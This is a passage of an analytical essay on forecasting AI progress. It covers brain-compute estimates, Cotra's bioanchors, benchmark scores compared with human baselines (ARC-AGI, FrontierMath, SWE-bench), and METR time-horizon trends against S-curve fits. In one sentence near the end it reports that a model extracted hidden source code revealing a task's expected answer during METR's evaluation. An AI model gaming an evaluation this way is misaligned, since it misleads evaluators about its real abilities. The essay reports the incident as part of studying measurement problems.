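Matching the brain takes memory as well as speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. A B200 holds just under 200 gigabytes, so by this measure a brain needs more than 500 chips, compared with half of one for speed. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the full version of Carlsmith's study, mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. The hardware must also move data between its parts. AI Impacts estimated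 in 2015 that hardware able to match the brain's internal communication would cost between $200 million and $7 billion, compared with about $100,000 for hardware that matched the lowest estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

Even if matching the brain's computing power takes 500 chips, a large company can easily afford them. Working out what software to run on them is harder.

### Running a system and training one

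Every figure so far is for running a trained system. Training one takes far more computation. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a photograph but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec had also expected learning to need more computing power. He imagined supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot.

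A person's own training takes little computation by comparison. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, its first 30 years come to about 10²⁴ FLOP, which the cluster of 100,000 chips could do in about an hour and a half. But nobody knows how to train a program to adult human ability with a human's amount of experience. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games of Go against itself in training, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

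Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much training would be enough. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, was interested in transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the approach as treating compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Her main formula is:

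training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model does in a "subjective second", the time in which it does as much thinking as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. She expected about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. KP^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network. Researchers estimate K and α from experiments.

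H, the "effective horizon length", is how many subjective seconds the model must work before it gets useful feedback on how well it did. A program that predicts the next word gets this feedback at once. Cotra thought answering customer-service calls would have a horizon of a few minutes at most, while some other abilities might take years to test. She considered anything from a second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon.

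The same cluster would need about 1,600 years at full speed to perform 10³¹ FLOP, and 16 billion years, longer than the age of the universe, to perform 10³⁸. If Cotra was right, hardware is far past human level for running a brain-like system but far short of what training one with the methods of 2020 would take.

Cotra divided her probability among several anchors. These included a "lifetime anchor", based on how much computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, and an "evolution anchor", based on all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, and raised its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP because machines learn less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor was about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She left a 10% chance that all her anchors were too low.

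In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now thought that training on short tasks might achieve more than she had assumed. Critics have mostly focused on the evolution anchor, which some readers had taken as an upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that evolution also needed an environment, and that simulating one would take computation the estimate leaves out. Recalculations based on animals' energy use gave slightly lower figures, from 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰. In practice, both corrections matter far less than Cotra's change of mind about short tasks, because horizon length accounts for most of the gap between 10³¹ and 10³⁸.

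Models with much less training than this could still be worth paying for. Cotra thought that models with short horizons, trained in much the same way as in 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. She listed customer service, routine programming and research assistance among the likely cases.

### Is hardware a good guide to capability?

Turchin admits that hardware as fast as a brain is not a mind, because even a correct model of a mind would need a long education. He still treats hardware growth as a good proxy for AI progress. His best reason is that neural networks had existed for decades but took off only when graphics chips made computation cheap. Cheap computation also lets researchers test new ideas quickly.

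He also argues from animals, whose abilities rise with the size of the cortex. The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, more than that of any other animal he mentions except one species of whale, which has 37 billion. The whale is a problem for his argument because it has more cortical neurons than humans but, as far as anyone can tell, less general intelligence.

Turchin's evidence from large networks is better. Performance grew with the logarithm of a network's size, so each tenfold increase in size improved it by about the same amount, and these gains were larger than those from cleverer designs. He expected networks to reach 100 trillion parameters, equal to the lower estimates of the brain's synapse count, around 2024. The leading openly released models of that year had fewer than a trillion, yet they wrote far better than anything available when he made the forecast, so the improvement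 didn't depend on matching the brain.

Finally, he says that faster hardware would lead to human-level AI even without new ideas, because researchers could eventually scan a human brain and run a model of it. This might work, but simulating a brain would take an estimated 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which is more than his threshold of 10¹⁶. It would also require a sufficiently detailed scan of a whole human brain, which nobody has.

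Brain-level hardware may not be enough to produce human-level AI. Carlsmith himself warns that the right software could be extremely hard to create even with computers fast enough to run it. Such hardware may not even be necessary, since a better method than the brain's could need less computing power. Turchin concludes that large companies face no hardware constraint on building human-level AI, and that algorithms are now the main limit. If so, faster hardware is a poor guide to what happens next. But he also warns that training very large networks could become prohibitively expensive, which is a hardware constraint. His two claims are consistent only if the first is about running a system and the second is about training one.

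Moravec replied that computing power is the "pacing factor" for AI, because people find better methods once they have the machines to try them on. At the end of the 1980s, programs that read printed text ran at about 10 million instructions per second and relied on rules that engineers had written for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 million, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples, and later ones learned everything that way, so engineers didn't have to work out the rules for reading first. Machine learning has since made Moravec's argument much stronger, because training turns computation and data into software that no programmer could have written.

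Moravec also explained in the reply why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second throughout, because the field bought cheaper machines and shared its money among more groups. So most AI researchers did not use the supercomputers in Shakirov's table. But the computing power available to AI programs also stayed flat during the boom of the early 1980s, so it can't explain the timing of the winters. Funding cuts also caused part of the stagnation, since laboratories that lost their military money in the 1970s had to make do with ageing equipment.

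If Moravec is right, progress should continue as long as computation keeps getting cheaper for AI researchers. His reply does not depend on how close the machines are to a brain's computing power. The reading programs that learned from examples ran with about a millionth of the computing power he estimated for the human brain, yet the post office found it worthwhile to pay for similar programs to sort handwritten mail.

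## Test scores compared with human scores

Test scores are better evidence for premise 2, the claim that AI is near human level, than comparisons of computers with the brain. Test scores measure what existing programs can do, while those comparisons show at most what a machine could do with the right software.

What counts as a "human-level" score depends on which people took the test, how much they practised, and whether the figure is their average or the highest score. We can't use such a score to judge abilities that the test doesn't cover.

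### Who the humans were

Shakirov compared ImageNet programs with a human error rate of 5.1%, as many others have done. That figure comes from one person, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 others for *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014). A second person, who practised on only 100 and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong. The best program of 2013 had an error rate of 11.2%, so if the second person is the standard, programs reached human level on ImageNet in 2013 rather than 2015.

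The first annotator also had help. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the first paper to claim a result better than 5.1%, describes a special interface that showed 13 example photographs beside each category name. People still confused similar categories, such as the 120 kinds of dog, or didn't know that the right category existed. Programs had trouble with different things. Even when Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result in each category from three years of entries, accuracy was as low as 59% in the hardest categories, which included hooks, restaurants and water bottles, though most people can easily recognize a water bottle. A program and a person can therefore have the same error rate but very different abilities, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result didn't show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

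*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports much more human testing. The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, are puzzles meant to need no special knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For the second version, 407 people from many occupations tried candidate puzzles. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. They got 62% of their attempts right. On the puzzles in the final test, they got 66% right, or 75% if every puzzle counts equally.

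Another human figure for ARC-AGI-2 is 100%, because each task was solved by at least two people. The test's makers ensured this by removing the tasks that fewer than two people solved. The figure doesn't mean that any one person solved them all. Suppose five people each solve 40% of the tasks, and each task is solved by exactly two of them. Together they solve 100%, but their average score is 40%. A model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 is well ahead of the average test-taker, but it still fails tasks that at least two ordinary people solved.

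ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so players must work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reports testing 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with similar pay and a cut-off of 30 minutes per game. It considered a game only if at least two people finished it. The score then depends on how many moves a player needs:

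level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the player's number of moves and h is the human baseline, the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%.

People who gave up don't affect h, so the baseline is better than the average test-taker. The squaring also penalizes slightly slow play heavily. Someone who finishes every level in one and a half times the baseline number of moves, which is an ordinary human performance, would score only 44%. So although humans can solve 100% of these games, a typical person would not score 100%.

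The rules also favor machines, because the people had a time limit and the programs do not. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves count, so a program can run for any length of time between them.

### How quickly models caught up

AI systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winner of the first contest in 2020 scored 20%, and by early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. At the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power, at an estimated $20,000 per task. The improvement came from letting programs search, reason or adapt while they worked on a problem, instead of only training them on more data beforehand.

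This is a problem for premise 3. A forecast based on the scores from 2020 to 2024 would have missed the jump, and one based on the growth of training compute would have predicted it years too early.

The later tests lasted months.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | about 85% (February 2026) | 9 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 |
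| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 |

The 85% comes from Sarma and colleagues, who attribute it to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. It exceeds all three figures for the average human score on ARC-AGI-2. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. According to the news outlet QbitAI, Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored 97.6%. OpenAI rounds this to 98%.

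Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, published on the same day but obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $18,817.

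The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. Many people then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a gain of about 55 points.

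The 62.7% figure is the right one for a trend line, because earlier models played under much the same conditions. The 99.9% figure is probably better for judging what the technology can do, since preserving a model's reasoning is useful for any long task, not just these games. A score achieved with a harness built for the test is a weaker guide, because the harness may help only with particular games. In the ARC Prize Foundation's trials, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0.0% on another.

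In the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it is better than human by the test's own measure. It was also more expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while people were paid roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

Scores from the official ARC-AGI-3 competition belong on neither line. Entrants must use openly available models and run them offline on a single graphics chip for at most nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*.

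### Faults in the tests

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid one answer option in MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to supply it. GPT-4 guessed correctly 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had seen some of the questions before.

Keeping ARC-AGI-2's scoring tasks private was supposed to prevent this. But a developer can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence is a reasoning transcript from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers and correctly translated them into ARC's colours (3 is green, 6 is magenta),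 although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much of the 85% came from practice.

Developers sometimes have closer ties to a test than the public knows. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. This is a good reason to prefer tests that no developer has seen, although it happened before Tier 4 existed and isn't evidence of cheating.

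Other tests contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified gives models real bugs to fix in open-source software and checks each fix by running test programs on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the whole set. According to the technology site The Decoder, at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

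The two faults distort a trend line in opposite directions. Contamination raises scores, and it tends to get worse as a test becomes famous and more people discuss its answers online. Faulty test cases lower scores, and their effect is greatest for models near the top of the scale. If the tests for 16% of the problems reject correct solutions, a flawless programmer would score about 84%. A model at 30% would hardly be affected, but as models improved, the curve would flatten below 84% and look like a slowdown. If a model then scored well above 84%, it would most likely have memorised the answers the faulty tests accept.

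Corrections to a test also make its earlier and later scores less comparable. Epoch AI published a revised FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. The early 5% and the later 97.6% are therefore scores on different versions of the test. The change is too small to explain the rise, because 97.6% of 43 is 42 problems, which would still be 84% of the original 50.

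So the steepness of these curves is unreliable, and so is any flattening near the top. Their general direction is much harder to explain away. Contamination can't easily account for Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, because the benchmark's makers built its private games to differ from the public ones. Practice on similar home-made games might have helped, though.

### From scores to finished work

A benchmark needs an answer key or some other automatic way of scoring, and most jobs don't have one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a test that doesn't need one. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each to an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out a long series of steps by itself. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the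 other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is used to. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, graphics chips for experiments and full internet access. One paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other scored 1, a "strong reject".

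The agents handled the engineering very well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled what the human researchers had tried at the start.

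When those ideas failed in small, weak experiments, the agents rejected them and moved on to less interesting ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Review programs kept criticising the drafts, often for the same faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of trying another approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

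Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on the questions, while the agents had days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Still, the grades were so low that bias probably doesn't explain them, and repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. The study was finished before Astra's release, so it doesn't show whether the newest models have the same weakness.

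Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments by other researchers in which agents matched or beat human experts at AI research tasks scored by a fixed measure, such as training a small model as quickly as possible. Agents seem to do well when they can try something, see a score and try again. If so, benchmarks overstate their ability, because every benchmark provides a score.

A second study measures what happened when ordinary programmers used AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards. For people who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, output rose by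 these factors:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each step towards a product customers could use. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had mostly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

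Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, decide what to build and get it ready for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the machine's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that code and human review start with equal weight. The standard formula is then

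output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent of −3 follows from the 0.25. If code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26%. Under these assumptions, a coding model could improve forever and have almost no further effect until something also speeds up the reviewing.

The study was not randomised, so developers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't in ways that matching misses. It also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and apps take time to become popular. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR with an even worse result for AI, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, which are now old, but believed they were 20% faster.

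Many companies would pay well for a 30% gain in finished releases. But that is much smaller than anyone would guess from the benchmark scores or the 17-fold rise in code, so it could still disappoint investors in the way Schank described.

### What passing a test proves

Sceptics conclude from this record that the tests were narrow. Each time, people described a benchmark as a measure of general ability, and the model that passed it still couldn't do most people's jobs. ARC Prize partly agrees. When Astra passed ARC-AGI-3, it called the result a major milestone but not artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is messier.

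The reply is that designers built these tests to be hard for the models of their day, and the models passed them anyway. ARC-AGI-2 made brute-force search harder. ARC-AGI-3 removed the instructions and penalised trial and error. If the abilities involved were as narrow as sceptics say, each new test should have lasted a long time, but the tests have lasted for shorter and shorter periods.

Anybody can call a test narrow after a machine has done well on it, so the sceptics' argument is weak unless they make a prediction in advance. ARC Prize made one before launching ARC-AGI-3. It expected that even a program able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person, but Astra needed fewer.

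But the way designers choose tasks weakens this reply too. They choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on every new test start near zero and have little room to fall. They also choose tasks that a computer can mark, which are the tasks that developers can most easily train on. We'd therefore expect a long run of beaten benchmarks whether AI were becoming generally capable or just very good at whatever can be marked automatically.

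Tasks without an answer key can distinguish between these two possibilities. The evidence from such tasks is thin, but so far it fits the sceptics' prediction better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with stronger models and more papers. If researchers who had spent months on a question gave an "accept" to an agent's paper on it, the test would be hard to dismiss as narrow, because they chose the question to learn the answer.

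## Whether the capability curve is exponential or S-shaped

Benchmark scores can't show whether AI is improving exponentially, because they stop at 100% and so flatten as they near the top, even if the models keep getting better. METR's time horizon avoids this problem because tasks can be any length. Much of the debate about premise 3, that the curves will continue, is therefore about METR's chart.

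### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began by timing skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts at a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script, one of the shortest tasks, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing stock trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

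Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.7 for each doubling of task length. It would succeed on 33% of two-hour tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 80% of fifteen-minute tasks. Its 80% time horizon would be fifteen minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

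The last step is a straight line through the logarithms:

log h = a + b × release date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale is an exponential curve, and its doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

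They trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because if the suite's long tasks happen to be easy for computers, every model's horizon will be too high but the line won't be much steeper.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in that time. The people METR timed were also new to each task. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code.

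### Doubling times and the latest values

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time now depends heavily on the start date used for the trend line.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original suite | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2019, enlarged suite | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
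| Since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, enlarged suite | 89 days | 17 times |

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a central date of mid-2029. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching one month from there takes 3.8 doublings, which would happen by April 2028 if each doubling takes 207 days, or by January 2027 if each takes 89 days.

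Part of the recent fast growth in AI time horizons may come from measuring progress by task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The best models made the easier jump between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024. Growth since then has taken place above 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain it.

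| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last two figures are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

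Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in March lowered their horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

METR warns on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added the warning on 8 May 2026, along with the entry for Mythos Preview, and the page had no newer entry by mid-August. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June but reported that the result depended heavily on how cheating was treated (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

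In November METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review account that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

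### A rival curve

An exponential isn't the only curve that fits METR's data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The curve approaches a ceiling, γ, but never reaches it. Its fitted inflection point is 6 June 2025, which implies that growth had already begun to slow. METR had dismissed S-curves partly because the inflection point in its own fit was far in the future.

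Ge and colleagues compared several curves by mean squared error. For each curve, they squared the difference between its value and METR's estimate for each model, then averaged the squares across models.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
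| Two-part model with flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The typical miss is the square root of the error, assuming the unit is minutes. The unit can't be hours, because a typical miss of five hours would be longer than any horizon in the data.

The comparison between the S-curve and METR's exponential is unfair because Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimising squared error in minutes, then judged both curves by that measure, on which the S-curve does more than twelve times better. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm, which treats being off by a factor of two as equally bad at any length. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models. A curve that gave GPT-2 a thousandth of a second instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 2,000 but add only about 0.001 to the sum of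 squared errors. Missing GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by 10% would add 188.

The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. All the errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves, so they don't show which curve forecasts better.

Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the curves were fitted to minimise different things, and they acknowledge that a model with more parameters has an advantage on the data used to fit it. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

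### Testing the ceiling

An S-curve of this kind reaches exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point. If that point is 6 June 2025, we can double the curve's height on that date to find the ceiling, then check whether any later model has exceeded it.

METR's data from the time give a fairly precise estimate of that height. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released on 16 April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July. A straight line between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling would be twice that, about 3 hours 26 minutes. It would be 3 hours 4 minutes using o3's value alone and 3 hours 40 minutes using Grok 4's. The S-curve typically misses by only five minutes, so its true ceiling is unlikely to be far outside this range.

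The time horizons for later models come from the enlarged suite, which gives longer estimates. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the old suite and 214 on the new one, though the March correction puts the new figure somewhere between 171 and 214. If the S-curve's ceiling rises in proportion, it becomes 4.3 to 5.4 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is more than twice that. The bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is close to the most generous version of the ceiling, so this model alone doesn't quite rule the ceiling out. But Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The original ceiling could hold only if the new suite had lengthened Mythos Preview's horizon almost fivefold, and it lengthened GPT-5's by at most 56%. METR also reports that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals.

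Newer results already cast doubt on the S-curve when Ge and colleagues published it on 9 February 2026. METR had added Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, in December, and GPT-5.2, with a horizon of about six hours, on 4 February. The fit used 15 models and included neither of these.

Wherever its ceiling is, a single S-curve also describes METR's whole series poorly, even if it passes close to the most recent points. An S-curve's percentage growth slows throughout its rise, so its doubling time only gets longer, and by the inflection point it is twice what it was at the start. In METR's data, the doubling time got shorter after 2023.

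So the single S-curve with an inflection in June 2025 is almost certainly wrong. This doesn't prove that growth is exponential, because an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would pass the same tests.

### Why early data can't settle it

An S-curve starts out looking like an exponential. In symbols, with L for the ceiling, k for the early growth rate and t₀ for the date of the inflection:

S-curve = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

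early exponential = L × e^(k(t − t₀))

Dividing the S-curve by its early exponential gives 1 − (S-curve / L), where L is the ceiling. The S-curve is therefore below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below, and at the inflection point it is 50% below.

Suppose the best time horizon is 12 hours and the S-curve's ceiling is 1,000 hours. The S-curve would be only 1.2% below an exponential, and with an early doubling time of seven months, its inflection point would be almost four years away. If the ceiling were 100 hours, the gap would be 12% and the inflection point would be 20 months away. METR can't detect either gap, because the top of its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom.

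METR makes a similar point against fitting S-curves. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in them produce wildly different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but a ceiling may still exist. METR prefers the exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, but the arithmetic above shows that we would see hardly any sign until the slowdown was close.

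### One S-curve after another

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which the later results don't refute. It splits ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from training larger models on more data. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem step by step before answering, as OpenAI began doing with o1-preview in September 2024. The reasoning term is zero for a model without such training. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the two multiply because reasoning helps little without a good base model. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

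By this account, growth from larger models was running out when reasoning was added and kept total capability rising. This explains how the doubling time could shorten, which a single S-curve can't explain. It also fits the late jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores.

The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, so results from before then can't distinguish them. AI models released in early 2026 did better than either curve would suggest. Doubling GPT-5's horizon on the new suite every seven months gives about five to six and a half hours by the release of Opus 4.6, roughly half the estimate for that model. Both curves may have been too low, though their forecasts fall within or very near the bottom of the interval around Opus 4.6's estimate.

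The two-part model also has a ceiling. After its inflection point, the reasoning part can at most double. The base part passed half its maximum in 2024, so it can't quite double. The total can therefore grow less than fourfold after June 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original 2 hours 17 minutes gives a little under seven hours at the start of July, and four times that is about 27 hours, or perhaps 34 to 42 on the enlarged suite. A reliable measurement well above that would refute the fitted model. METR had no tasks for such a measurement until November, because its suite couldn't measure reliably beyond 16 hours, just before the two forecasts began to separate.

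But the evidence for the 2026 inflection is weak. The predicted inflection comes more than six months after the last model in the data, and at most seven of the 15 models had any training in reasoning. Predicting it requires extrapolating beyond the data, just as predicting continued growth does. Ge and colleagues also assumed the plateau by choosing S-curves for both parts of their model. They write that the idea that progress will stop without further breakthroughs is "baked into" the model.

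They also prove a theorem about the product of k technologies that each follow an S-curve, with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each technology that passes its inflection lowers the growth rate by about one. With three technologies, the product grows roughly like e^(3x), then e^(2x), then eˣ, before leveling off.

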